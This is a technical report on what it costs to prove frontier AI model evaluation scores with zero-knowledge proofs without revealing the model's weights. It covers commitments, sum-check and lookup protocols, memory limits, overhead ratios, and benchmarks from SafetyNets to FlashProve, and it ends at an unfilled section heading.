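# The cost of zero-knowledge proofs for evaluations of frontier AI models

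## What has to be proved, and how its cost is counted

AI developers measure what a model can do by giving it a set of prompts and scoring its answers. The developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, mostly keep them secret, so an outsider who reads the score cannot repeat the test. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, allow an outsider to check the score without seeing the model. The developer runs the test and publishes the score with a file that a sceptic can check by computer. If the check passes, one particular secret model produced the answers behind the score. In principle this works for any computation, but building the file takes far more computing than running the model, and it is not clear that anyone could do it for a full test of a frontier model.

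### A halt that depends on a score

Suppose two rival states agree that a developer must stop training a model once it scores above a set limit on a test of, say, weapons knowledge. A developer in one state reports a score just below the limit. The other state will want proof, but the developer will not hand over a model worth billions.

In many of the treaty proposals that Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), evaluation results decide whether a developer may continue developing or deploying a model. Their own draft would give an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development. The tests are mostly dangerous-capability evaluations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes these as measuring performance on proxy tasks, because the danger itself often can't be tested directly. An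 evaluator can't test whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but can test whether the model helps the amateur answer multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. Developers then set the pass threshold below the dangerous level to leave a safety buffer. Despite their weaknesses, these evaluations produce a score and a threshold, and a proof can handle both.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no agreement with such a trigger. The dialogue and incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 have no enforcement or verification mechanism, as War on the Rocks pointed out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless examines how governance goals could become concrete, checkable claims. It lists proof-based verification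 as one of three complementary approaches, alongside oversight and infrastructure.

In such a deal, the developer may want to hide the model itself and the evaluator may want to hide the test prompts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Lawfare describes the cryptographic solution in general terms. One state runs a known program on its private data and shows the other state the result in a form that lets the other state confirm that the right program ran on the right data.

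Companies also have a use for this tool. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) worry that a vendor could tune a model for safety, report the good results and then serve customers a different model that performs better, much as Volkswagen did with its engines. (A zkSNARK is a compact zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between the parties.) The mathematics is the same whether the company wants a high score, as this vendor does, or a low one, as a developer facing a halt does.

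### Provers, verifiers and commitments

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the classroom example, the prover claims that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour, but they look identical to the verifier, who is colour-blind. The verifier puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A prover who can see the difference always answers correctly, whereas one who is lying has to guess and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Enough correct answers therefore convince the verifier that the colours differ, without revealing which ball is red.

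Soundness means that a false statement has only a tiny probability of passing the check. In AI evaluations, the prover is the developer and the verifier is a regulator or another state.

Commitments are meant to prevent a developer from cheating by proving something true about the wrong model. A commitment is a short string that the developer computes from the hidden data and publishes. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), which presents a proof system for language models, requires the commitment to be hiding, meaning that the string leaks nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that nobody with realistic computing power can find other data that fit the same string. The developer therefore cannot switch to another model after publishing the string. The verifier still has to know that the string belongs to the model covered by the agreement, so in the *NanoZK* (2026) protocol the verifier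 compares the commitment with the model's announced identity.

The hidden data here are the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of them. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, it takes a sequence of tokens, combines them with the weights through a stack of layers, and produces at each position a probability for every possible next token. The software uses a rule to pick one, appends it to the text, and starts the next pass. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes, and the proof has to account for the arithmetic in all of them.

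### The full statement

The claim behind a score has four ingredients:

- H(W), the commitment to the weights W, which the developer should publish before it sees the test;
- x1, …, xN, the prompts;
- y1, …, yN, the model's outputs;
- S, the score, which a fixed rule g computes from the prompts and outputs.

The prover then has to show that it knows weights W matching H(W), such that yi = f(xi, W) for every i from 1 to N, and S = g(x1, y1, …, xN, yN). Here f is the model's computation, and g includes any answer key. South and colleagues give essentially this statement, with the average error over a labelled dataset as one example of g.

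Only the developer knows the weights, but the architecture, meaning the layout of the layers in f, is generally not secret. Sun and colleagues assume it is public, and South and colleagues concede that their proofs leak its general form. That is a significant disclosure for a company that publishes no technical details.

Model outputs can be either public or hidden. In South and colleagues' design, the option that takes less computation bundles the individual proofs with the outputs, so that anyone can work out the score S. Anyone can then also train a copycat model on the outputs or search them for faults the test didn't cover. The other option adds a proof that S follows from hidden outputs, and reveals only S. This extra proof is also useful in a weapons test, because correct answers about pathogens should not be published. A treaty body could make do with a proof that S is below the threshold,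 without learning S itself.

Prompts can stay hidden from the public and rival developers, but hiding them from the prover is much harder because the prover has to run the model on them.

Cryptographers call the prover's secret values the witness. *ZKProphet* (2025), a study of proof systems on graphics processors, gives the general form as f(x, w) = y, where x is a public input and w is the private witness. For a language model, the witness includes the weights and all the intermediate results, and *NanoZK* also includes the prompt.

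No such proof shows that the test was a good one, or that the developer submitted its strongest model.

### Five costs

FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, is a useful example because all five costs have been reported for it. The figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and are for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters (weights). A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights to process any given token, in this case about 17 billion "active" parameters.

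- Prover time is the computing time that it takes to build the proof. FlashProve gets through about 110 tokens per second on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU (graphics processor), with 24 ordinary processor cores beside it. A request of 1,024 tokens thus takes a little over nine seconds.
- Prover memory is what the machine must hold while it builds the proof: one GPU with 80 GB, plus about 290 GB of main memory.
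- One-time setup is the work that the prover does once per model, chiefly committing to the weights. It takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests.
- Proof size is what the prover sends to the verifier: 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request, on top of a commitment of 6.5 MB that the verifier downloads once.
- Verification time is what the check takes: about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on a single thread.

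Proof size and verification time are seldom the obstacle. Ten thousand proofs of that size take up about 188 GB, which fits on one disk, and checking them would take a single thread about 58 hours. Setup is also a small share of the total work when the test is long, but a developer who wants to prove scores for many versions of a model must repeat it for each one.

Whether a proof is feasible depends on the prover's time and memory. The prover often has far more work to do than the verifier. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports running the zkLLM code on a model with 7 billion parameters. The prover needed 388.3 seconds and the verifier 2.36 seconds, for a proof of 183 kB. Prover time grows with every prompt and every token, and proving occupies GPUs that the developer would rather use for training.

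Spending more money can shorten the proving time, since proofs for separate prompts can run on separate machines. South and colleagues recommend a "predict, then prove" routine, in which the model runs at normal speed, the prover saves the data it will need, and the proofs follow minutes or days later. This suits an evaluation, where the total cost matters, not the delay on any single answer.

Memory is a stricter limit, because a proof that does not fit on the machine cannot be built. South and colleagues found that memory was their main limit. Their system first compiles the model into a proving key, a file that the prover must keep in memory. For a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, that key was 219 GB. FlashProve uses memory of the same order for a model with 1.6 million times as many parameters, because it streams the weights through in layer-sized pieces. Memory use therefore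 depends at least as much on the design of the prover as on the size of the model.

### The overhead ratio and what it divides by

Raw seconds are hard to compare across models and machines. In October 2025, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, asked cryptographers to report the time a computation takes with the cryptography divided by the time it takes without, in a post that Coinpedia quoted in *Vitalik Buterin Proposes New Way to Measure Ethereum's Crypto Performance*. A developer who knows how long a program runs can multiply that time by the ratio to estimate how long it would take with the cryptography. PANews reported Buterin's caveat that the ratio still depends on the hardware, because proving and plain running use different operations and differ in how well they run in parallel and in how they use memory.

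For language models this caveat matters a great deal. Take an invented prover that needs 100 seconds of GPU time per token for a model of about 30 billion parameters. The model itself can run in very different ways:

| How the model runs without a proof | Time per token | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One processor core | 10 seconds | 10 |
| One GPU serving one user | 0.02 seconds | 5,000 |
| One GPU serving a large batch of users | 0.0002 seconds | 500,000 |

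The proof is the same in every row. The two GPU rows differ so much because a GPU serving one user spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, while a GPU serving hundreds at once fetches them once and uses them for everybody. Thousands of test prompts can run in large batches, so the bottom row is the right one for the cost of an evaluation. The middle row is relevant to someone waiting for a single proved answer. The top row makes the prover look more efficient than it is, because it uses a single core as the baseline.

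Proving time, the numerator of the overhead ratio, also depends on hardware. *ZKProphet* reports that provers run up to about 200 times faster on GPUs than on CPUs, so a ratio means little unless the paper names the hardware used for both the proof and the original computation.

FlashProve does state the baseline for its ratio, which is the same model running in 8-bit numbers on eight H100s under vLLM, a common program for serving models. The ratio is about 72 per GPU across runs and about 94 at the heaviest load, probably because the baseline gets more efficient as the load grows. Multiplying the prover's speed by the ratio gives roughly 8,000 tokens per second per GPU for the unproved model. If the baseline had been the same eight GPUs serving one user at, say, 100 tokens per second, the prover would have come out almost nine times faster than the model, with no change to the proof.

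"Seconds per token" is similarly ambiguous. One forward pass over a text of 2,000 tokens yields a prediction at all 2,000 positions. If proving that pass takes 400 seconds, one paper may report 400 seconds per token, counting only the newest token, and another may report 0.2, dividing the time by all 2,000. The second figure is fair when one proof covers a finished answer. Each prediction depends only on the tokens before it, so a single pass over the complete text reproduces every prediction the model made while generating the answer. The 0.2 figure does not apply to a system like that of South and colleagues, which needs a separate proof for each generated token. For an answer of 500 tokens, 400 seconds per token comes to more than two days of proving, and 0.2 seconds per token comes to 100 seconds.

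## How the proofs work and what theory says they must cost

Today's language models are transformers, which are stacks of up to a hundred or so layers with much the same structure. A prover can handle the whole model by repeating what it does for one layer, so looking at one layer is enough to see where the prover's work comes from.

A text of T tokens enters the layer as a table of numbers with one row per token and d columns, where the width d is several thousand in a large model. Nearly all the arithmetic consists of multiplying this table by weight matrices. The layer performs other operations between these multiplications. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, normalisation rescales each row to a standard size, and an activation function applies a fixed nonlinear formula to each number. Softmax is part of attention, the step that combines information from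 different tokens. Attention runs in several parallel units called heads, and each head scores every token against itself and all earlier tokens, producing about T²/2 scores.

### From decimals to a finite field

Proof systems calculate in a finite field. For a prime p, this is the set of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, with the result of each addition or multiplication replaced by its remainder on division by p. With p = 101, for example, 60 + 70 = 29. The ordinary rules of algebra still hold, and there is no overflow or rounding. Random checks are also reliable in a large field, because two different polynomials of degree k in one variable agree at no more than k points. If p is much larger than k, a verifier who compares them at one random point will almost certainly see that they differ.

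The model's numbers are decimals, which the prover first has to turn into whole numbers (quantisation). *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues), a proof system for the small language model GPT-2, essentially writes each number as x = S·q, where S is a scale and q is a 16-bit integer. With S = 0.001, 0.732 becomes 732 and 0.250 becomes 250. Their product, 183,000, is in millionths, so the prover divides it by 1,000 to return to thousandths, which gives 183, and rounds where necessary. Without this step the numbers would grow from layer to layer until they wrapped around p. Rounding makes the model slightly less accurate. It also adds work for the prover, because it is neither an addition nor a multiplication and needs its own proof.

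The field has to be far larger than the numbers in the model. zkLLM, by Sun and colleagues, needs a prime with at least about twice as many bits as the security level, because the best known attacks on its type of commitment take roughly as many steps as the square root of the field's size. The usual 128-bit security therefore requires 256-bit numbers, so a weight that takes up one byte when the model runs can take up 32 bytes in the proof. Other designs use fields of about 64 bits, or 8 bytes.

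### Checking a matrix product at a random point

Checking a matrix product can be much cheaper than calculating it, as Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry should be 50. The verifier picks a random vector, say x = (3, 5), and works out both sides of the equation C·x = A·(B·x):

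- B·x = (5·3 + 6·5, 7·3 + 8·5) = (45, 61)
- A·(B·x) = (1·45 + 2·61, 3·45 + 4·61) = (167, 379)
- C·x = (19·3 + 22·5, 43·3 + 51·5) = (167, 384)

The second entries differ, so the claim is false. The check would miss this error only if the second entry of x were 0, which happens with probability 1/p. The check saves no work on a 2 by 2 matrix, but for n by n matrices it takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³. With n = 8,192, that is about 200 million instead of 550 billion.

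Freivalds' check requires the verifier to hold all three matrices. In a language model, B is secret, and anyone who saw enough of A and C could solve for it. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) gave a protocol that avoids handing the matrices to the verifier, and most fast provers for language models now build on it.

The protocol treats each matrix as a polynomial. Number the rows and columns in binary, so that a 2 by 2 matrix needs one bit for the row and one for the column. Then take the simplest polynomial that gives the right entry whenever its variables are 0 or 1. For the correct product this is

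C(x, y) = 19(1 − x)(1 − y) + 22(1 − x)y + 43x(1 − y) + 50xy.

Setting x = 1 and y = 0 gives 43, the entry in the second row and first column. The variables can also take other values, such as x = 2, where the polynomial mixes several entries, and changing a single entry changes its value almost everywhere. Thaler's identity holds at every point (r1, r2):

C(r1, r2) = Σ_b A(r1, b) · B(b, r2)

Here b runs over the binary labels of A's columns. If r1 = 2 and r2 = 3, the left side is 100. On the right, A(2, b) is −1 times A's first row plus 2 times its second, which gives 5 for b = 0 and 6 for b = 1. Similarly, −2 times B's first column plus 3 times its second gives 8 and 10. The sum is 5·8 + 6·10 = 100, which matches the left side. The false matrix with 51 in the corner would give 106 on the left.

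The verifier cannot add up the right side without knowing A and B, so the two parties run the sum-check protocol, which reduces a claim about a sum to a claim about one random point. The prover sends the polynomial

g(X) = A(2, X) · B(X, 3) = (5 + X)(8 + 2X) = 40 + 18X + 2X².

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, picks a random value, for example X = 4, and calculates g(4) = 144. The prover must now show that A(2, 4) · B(4, 3) = 144, which is true because the two values are 9 and 16. A prover defending the false total of 106 would have to send a different quadratic, which could match the true g at two values of X at most. The verifier's random choice would therefore almost certainly leave the prover with a false claim about A or B. Larger matrices need one such round for each bit of b, so 8,192 columns need 13 rounds. Each round halves the number of terms in the sum.

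Two claims remain, one about A and one about B. B contains the weights, and the prover proves the claim about it by opening its commitment at that point. A is the output of the previous step in the model, so the claim about A(2, 4) has the same form as the original claim about C. The two parties repeat the procedure backwards through the model until they reach the prompt, and the prover never sends an intermediate matrix.

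The polynomial g would leak information about the secret matrices, so zero-knowledge versions hide it behind random polynomials. Sun and colleagues call the added overhead negligible. The verifier does not have to be online. In the usual non-interactive form, the prover derives each random number from a hash of its previous messages, so it cannot choose convenient ones.

### The extra work for one weight matrix

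Multiplying a T by d matrix A, with one row per token, by a d by d weight matrix B takes T·d² multiplications. To prove the result, the prover mixes the rows of A into one row, which takes about T·d steps, and the columns of B into one column, which takes about d² steps. The sum-check rounds then work on these two lists of length d, which halve each round, so they add only a few times d steps. The added work therefore grows as T·d + d². Sun and colleagues and Qu and colleagues give the same formula for their provers.

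With d = 8,192 and T = 2,048, the multiplication takes about 137 billion steps and the proof adds about 84 million. The ratio is about 1,640. In general it is T·d/(T + d), so it depends heavily on how many tokens go through the matrix together:

| Tokens T (d = 8,192) | Multiplication steps per added proof step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 128 | 126 |
| 2,048 | 1,640 |
| 65,536 | 7,280 |

Thaler tested the protocol on two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices. Multiplying them with ordinary integers took 18.23 seconds, and the proof added 0.13 seconds, or 0.7 per cent. FlashProve's overhead ratio is much higher, between 72 and 94. If proving a language model involved only matrix products, it would take little longer than running the model.

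Part of the gap comes from field arithmetic. In Thaler's test, the same matrix product took 73.65 seconds in a 61-bit field, four times as long as with ordinary integers. A 254-bit number fills four machine words, so multiplying two of them by the textbook method takes at least 16 word multiplications, plus finding the remainder. GPUs have special circuits for multiplying small numbers in bulk, but none for numbers of this size. Proving a matrix product takes far fewer steps than computing it, which can offset much of this slowdown. At 2,048 tokens, a proof step could take 1,640 times as long as a model step before the proof took as long as the multiplication.

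Qu and colleagues also avoided most of the slow multiplications. A 16-bit weight has only about 65,000 possible values, so the prover can use repeated addition to build a table of each value's product with a given field element, then look up the products it needs. For one of GPT-2's larger weight matrices, this replaces 8.4 million field multiplications and 4.2 million additions with about 4.5 million additions. They estimate a tenfold saving on that step and measured a six- to sevenfold speed-up in proving the matrix products. Most of the remaining computation in a proof is therefore outside the matrix products.

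### Lookup arguments for everything else

Softmax needs exponentials and division, which a field's addition and multiplication don't directly provide. Earlier systems imitated each operation with many additions and multiplications, up to thousands for a single division according to Qu and colleagues. Newer ones use a lookup argument, which proves that secret values all appear in a public table. For example, the table might list every permitted input to an exponential next to its rounded output. The prover then only has to show that its input-output pairs are rows of the table.

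The version that Sun and colleagues use relies on fractions. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the secret values are 1, 3 and 1. The prover counts how often it used each row, which gives 0, 2, 0 and 1, and commits to these counts. If every secret value is in the table, then

1/(X + 1) + 1/(X + 3) + 1/(X + 1) = 0/(X + 0) + 2/(X + 1) + 0/(X + 2) + 1/(X + 3)

for every X. Had the prover slipped in a 5, the left side would contain 1/(X + 5), and no choice of counts on the right could produce that term. The verifier picks a random X, and the sum-check protocol confirms that the two sides agree there. To check pairs of inputs and outputs, the prover first merges each pair into one number with another random value. The work grows with the number of lookups plus the length of the table.

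For division and square roots, the prover supplies the answer as "advice" and proves that it lies in the right range, so no table of results is needed. If z is x/y rounded to the nearest integer, then y(2z − 1) ≤ 2x < y(2z + 1). For x = 47 and y = 10, z = 5 passes because 90 ≤ 94 < 110, while z = 4 fails because 94 is not below 90. The range check is also a lookup, in a table of consecutive integers. This table may need more than four billion rows, but Lasso, the lookup protocol that Qu and colleagues use, splits it into shorter tables. If it is split into two, the prover commits to about six values per lookup, plus about 131,000 more however many lookups there are.

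Softmax needs one more technique, because each output depends on a whole row of scores and no table could list every possible row. Sun and colleagues subtract a constant from each row, chosen so that the exponentials add up to 1 and no division is needed. The prover proves that the outputs add up to 1 within a small tolerance. This confines the constant to a narrow range, so the prover doesn't have to prove that it calculated the constant correctly. It also splits each exponent into digits. Because e^−(a + 100b) equals e^−a times e^−100b, two tables of 100 entries can replace one with 10,000.

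Each lookup is cheap, but a layer needs a great many of them. Every number that leaves a matrix product needs a rounding check, and the activation function and normalisation add about one check per number. That makes some multiple of T·d per layer. On top of this come the attention scores, whose number grows with T². Qu and colleagues merge neighbouring rounding steps wherever they can, which removes many checks without adding numerical error. After merging, the attention step of one GPT-2 layer still needs h·T(T + 1)/2 + T·d rounding checks, where h is the number of heads. GPT-2 has 12 heads and a width of 768:

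| Text length | Checks on attention scores | Other checks in the attention step |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 6,336 | 24,576 |
| 1,024 tokens | 6,297,600 | 786,432 |

Qu and colleagues ran their tests at 32 tokens, where the scores account for a fifth of the checks. At 1,024 tokens, the longest text GPT-2 accepts, they account for eight ninths. Even at 32 tokens, lookups took 12.1 of the prover's 21.8 seconds. Matrix products make up most of the computation in running the model but only a small part of the work of proving it.

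The overhead ratio should therefore fall as models get wider. If the width d doubles, the matrix work per token quadruples, while the number of rounding checks outside the attention scores only doubles. A ratio measured on a narrow model therefore probably overstates the ratio for a wide one with the same prover and text length. The effect is weaker for mixture-of-experts models, whose weights are split into many narrower matrices.

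### What commitments cost

The sum-check rounds end in claims about hidden data, which the prover can prove only against a commitment to that data. Sun et al. and Qu et al. both use a commitment scheme called Hyrax. The prover assigns a fixed point on an elliptic curve to each position in a list, multiplies each point by the hidden value at that position, and adds up the results with some randomness. (Points on an elliptic curve can be added together, but nobody knows how to recover the multipliers from the result.) The sum is hiding and binding, as a commitment must be.

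The work of committing grows in proportion to the number of values, and each value takes a lot of computation. Multiplying a curve point by a 16-bit number takes a few hundred field multiplications, and multiplying it by a full 254-bit number takes a few thousand, although good software shares much of this work among many values. The difference matters for lookups because weights and rounded results are small numbers, but the fractions 1/(X + 1) in the example above become full-sized field elements, and the zkLLM prover has to commit to all of them.

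Hyrax keeps the verifier's share of the work small. It commits to a list of D values with about √D curve points, so a weight matrix with 67 million entries needs about 8,192 points. It also requires no trusted setup, a procedure discussed below.

The prover commits to the weights only once, but intermediate values are different for every prompt, so it has to commit to the rounded results and the lookup data each time. Results that pass straight from a matrix product to a simple addition need no commitment, because the sum-check protocol carries the claim about them from one operation to the next. Prover designs differ considerably in how many values they commit to, and those that commit to fewer are usually faster.

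### Whole answers and whole batches

Proving an evaluation is easier than proving each word of a chatbot's output as it appears, because the answers are complete when proving starts and there are many of them from the same model.

Suppose a prompt and its answer have 1,000 tokens each. If the prover handled each of the answer's 1,000 passes from scratch, it would have to cover texts of 1,000 tokens, 1,001 tokens and so on up to 1,999, or about 1.5 million token positions. Models avoid repeating this work by storing intermediate results from earlier passes, but a proof would then have to track what the model wrote to memory and read back, which also takes a lot of computation. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies the finished text in a single pass. That pass reproduces every prediction, so the prover covers only 1,999 positions, about 750 times fewer.

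The single pass also reduces the prover's sum-check work relative to the multiplication being proved, as the table of ratios shows. When the model processes one token at a time using stored results, each weight matrix is multiplied by one row at a time, and the sum-check takes as much work as the multiplication. With 2,000 rows at once, it takes less than a thousandth as much work as the multiplication.

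The prover must still show that each token in the answer is the one the model's selection rule gives. If the rule always takes the most probable token, the proof must compare that token's probability with that of every other token in the vocabulary. If the rule involves chance, the parties must fix the random numbers beforehand. Otherwise, a developer who wants a low score could generate many answers and keep the worst.

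The prover can extend this to a batch of N prompts by stacking their rows and running one sum-check per weight matrix. This reduces the added work from N·(T·d + d²) to N·T·d + d², because the prover mixes the columns of the weight matrix once instead of N times. With d = 8,192, the added work falls by a factor of about five for 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens each, and by a factor of about 77 for 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 100 tokens each. The prover also opens the weight commitment only once for the whole batch. Thaler proved more generally that when any computation is repeated on many inputs, the verifier's preparation and the prover's overhead relative to running the computation depend on the size of one copy, not on the number of copies.

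Batching doesn't reduce the number of lookups or committed intermediate values, because each token adds its own. Attention is also computed separately for each prompt, which at least keeps the T² term from growing with batch size. Since lookups take more than half of the prover's time in zkGPT, batching alone cannot bring the overhead ratio near 1.

### Families of proof system

The provers described so far are specialised for neural networks. Much of the earlier work used general-purpose systems, which can prove any computation written in a certain form.

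Groth16 and Halo2 work on an arithmetic circuit, which is a complete list of additions and multiplications and the connections between them. The matrix product above needs 137 billion multiplication gates in this form, and the prover must do work for each one. A random check can shrink the circuit. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, adapts such a check to a proof system in the PLONK family, which includes Halo2. It folds the columns of the input and the rows of the weight matrix into polynomials in a random number z, which reduces the number of constraints from about T·d² to about T·d + d². Wang also reuses the proof for a weight matrix in later multiplications. This reuse needs care because the folded weights depend on z, and a prover who knows z before fixing its answers could construct a false answer that passes.

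Even with smaller circuits, PLONK-style provers have to run Fourier transforms on very long lists, and the time these transforms take grows slightly faster than the size of the circuit. Qu and colleagues credit much of their prover's speed advantage over an earlier PLONK-based prover to avoiding them.

The proof systems also differ in whether they need a trusted setup. In Groth16, somebody has to generate public parameters for each circuit from secret random numbers and then destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Rival states could generate the parameters jointly, which is safe as long as one participant is honest, but they would have to repeat the process for every new architecture. PLONK needs such a setup only once and can reuse the parameters for other circuits up to a maximum size. Halo2 can run without a trusted setup.

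Sum-check provers such as zkLLM and zkGPT use the regular structure of a neural network directly. They prove matrix products with the least computation and, with a commitment scheme like Hyrax, need no trusted setup. Their proofs are larger than those of Groth16 or PLONK (about 100 kB for zkGPT), but this hardly matters for an evaluation. The main drawback is that cryptographers have to design a protocol for each type of operation, and a frontier model with an unusual layer may need a new one.

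A zero-knowledge virtual machine proves that a simulated processor ran an ordinary program correctly, instruction by instruction. It is the most convenient option for programmers because they don't have to design a circuit, and any setup the system needs works for all programs. But each multiplication in the model becomes at least one processor instruction, usually with several more to fetch and store the numbers, and the prover has to account for all of them. Unless the machine has a special shortcut for matrices, it can't use the random check to avoid this work. Virtual machines are better suited to the small programs around the model, such as the one that compares answers with the answer key and adds up the score.

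| | Groth16 | Halo2 | Sum-check provers | Virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof work for a matrix product | T·d², less with random checks | T·d², less with random checks | T·d + d² | several times T·d² |
| Memory | grows with the circuit | grows with the circuit | grows with weights and intermediate values | limited by cutting the run into segments |
| Trusted setup | for each circuit | none, or one for many circuits | none with Hyrax | none, or one for all programs |

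Other systems require the verifier to take part while the prover works. They can be fast, but Qu and colleagues report that the two sides exchange gigabytes of data for a single GPT-2 proof. The proof also convinces only the verifier who took part. Two states might accept that limit, but such a proof wouldn't help a company that wants to convince the public.

### How much memory a prover needs

Memory is the main constraint on provers that use general circuits. Multiplying two n by n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ steps but only about n² memory, since the computer can discard each product once it has added it to the total. A prover that works on the written-out circuit may have to keep all n³ products. Thaler expected that, as provers became faster, they would run out of memory long before they ran out of time. The 219 GB proving key mentioned earlier, for a toy language model, fits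 this expectation. Thaler's matrix protocol needs almost no memory beyond what the multiplication takes.

For a sum-check prover that holds everything at once, a rough formula is

M = (P + V) · s,

where P is the number of weights, V is the number of intermediate values, and s is the number of bytes per field element. A model with a trillion weights then needs 8 terabytes for the weights alone in a 64-bit field (s = 8), and 32 terabytes in a 256-bit field (s = 32). Stored as 8-bit numbers, the same weights would take up 1 terabyte.

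V depends on the text. In an invented model with 100 layers, a width d of 8,192 and 64 heads, a text of 2,048 tokens produces about 47 billion intermediate values if the prover keeps 20·d values per token and layer plus the attention scores. These values occupy 0.4 terabytes at 8 bytes each or 1.5 terabytes at 32. For a single prompt, the weights take up far more space than the intermediate values. For a batch of 1,000 such prompts, the intermediate values would take up 376 or 1,500 terabytes, so a developer who wants the full saving from batching has to avoid storing them all at once.

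A prover can spread the work over many machines. Storing the trillion weights alone would take 100 GPUs with 80 GB each at 8 bytes per weight, or 400 at 32 bytes. Gailly and colleagues report that distributing the proof shortens the proving time and reduces the memory each machine needs. Wang splits the matrices into small segments, proves each one separately and merges the proofs in pairs until one is left, so no machine has to hold more than a segment. Merging adds work because each merged proof has to show that the two proofs it combines pass their checks.

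The prover can also keep the weights in their compact form and convert one layer at a time. If the trillion weights are spread evenly over 100 layers, one layer needs 80 GB at 8 bytes per weight or 320 GB at 32 bytes. FlashProve, which streams its weights this way, uses less than one byte of main memory per weight.

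## Measurements on small networks, 2017 to 2024

Between 2017 and 2024, researchers tested proofs on networks that recognised digits, classified photographs or generated short pieces of text. Provers have since become faster, so these timings no longer indicate how long a proof takes today. They still show which parts of the problem were hard. The first attempt to prove an evaluation also dates from this period.

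### SafetyNets and zkCNN

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) extended Thaler's protocol for matrix products to whole neural networks. One test used a network that recognised speech sounds, with three hidden layers of 2,000 units each and about 12 million weights, running on an Intel Core i7 laptop processor. Proving a batch of answers added 5 per cent to the network's running time. The verifier's check was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network, with the largest speed-ups on large batches.

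The overhead was so low because SafetyNets left out most of what makes a proof slow to produce. The verifier knew the weights, so the prover did not have to hide or commit to anything. The network also needed no lookups, because its activation function squared each number, which can be done directly in a finite field. Squaring makes numbers grow quickly from layer to layer, and the speech network needed a 127-bit field to hold them. The 5 per cent figure is also low because Ghodsi and colleagues compared the prover with the same network running in field arithmetic, which is much slower than ordinary integer arithmetic.

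*zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) hid the weights and supported the operations that image classifiers used, including ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The largest model was VGG-16, a classifier with 16 layers and 15 million weights. Proving one answer took 88.3 seconds, and the verifier checked the 341 kB proof in 59 milliseconds.

Most of the work in such a classifier is convolution, in which the network slides a small grid of weights across the image, multiplying and adding at every position. A circuit that lists all these multiplications is very large. A Fourier transform replaces the sliding with a single multiplication per point, and Liu and colleagues found a sum-check protocol that proves the transform in time proportional to the amount of data. As with matrix products, proving the result then takes fewer steps than computing it, at least for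 large inputs. They report a 1,264-fold speed-up over earlier schemes, but this figure compares their measured time with an estimate of about 31 hours for an older system.

### ImageNet on a general-purpose prover

Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, used the general-purpose system Halo2 instead of designing a protocol for neural networks. They proved answers from MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of full-sized photographs, whereas earlier work had used thumbnails. Their versions of the model had fewer than 3.5 million weights, and they ran the prover on a cloud machine with 128 processor threads and 1 TB of memory. A proof took 163 seconds for the smallest version, whose top five guesses included the right label 59 per cent of the time, and 2,458 seconds (41 minutes) for a version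 whose top five included it 79 per cent of the time.

Lookups made this possible. After each sum of products, the network has to rescale the result and clip it to the range from 0 to 255. Kang and colleagues combined much of the rescaling, clipping and ReLU into a single lookup. Each layer has its own scale factor and would normally need its own table, so they rewrote the factors as fractions with a common denominator, which let all the layers share one table.

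"Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs" estimates that zkCNN would have needed at least 1,597 seconds for the paper's smallest model, a reduced MobileNet v2. That is ten times as long as the paper's own prover took. The estimate was scaled up from zkCNN's published times without running zkCNN, and it looks too high. Even the full-sized MobileNet v2 takes about 602 million operations, slightly fewer than the VGG-16 that zkCNN proved in 88 seconds, and the reduced version is much smaller.

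The times also leave out the commitment to the weights. Kang and colleagues commit by computing a hash of the weights inside the proof, which takes about as long as proving the model's answer. A proof for an evaluation needs the commitment, so it would take roughly twice as long.

The estimated cost of proving the smallest model's accuracy, including the commitment, depends on how precise the result must be. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the true accuracy is no more than 5 percentage points below the claimed figure takes 600 test images and about $100. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes 14,979 images and about $2,500. Both estimates work out at around 17 cents per answer, for a classifier small enough to run on a phone.

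### A compiler and a small GPT-2

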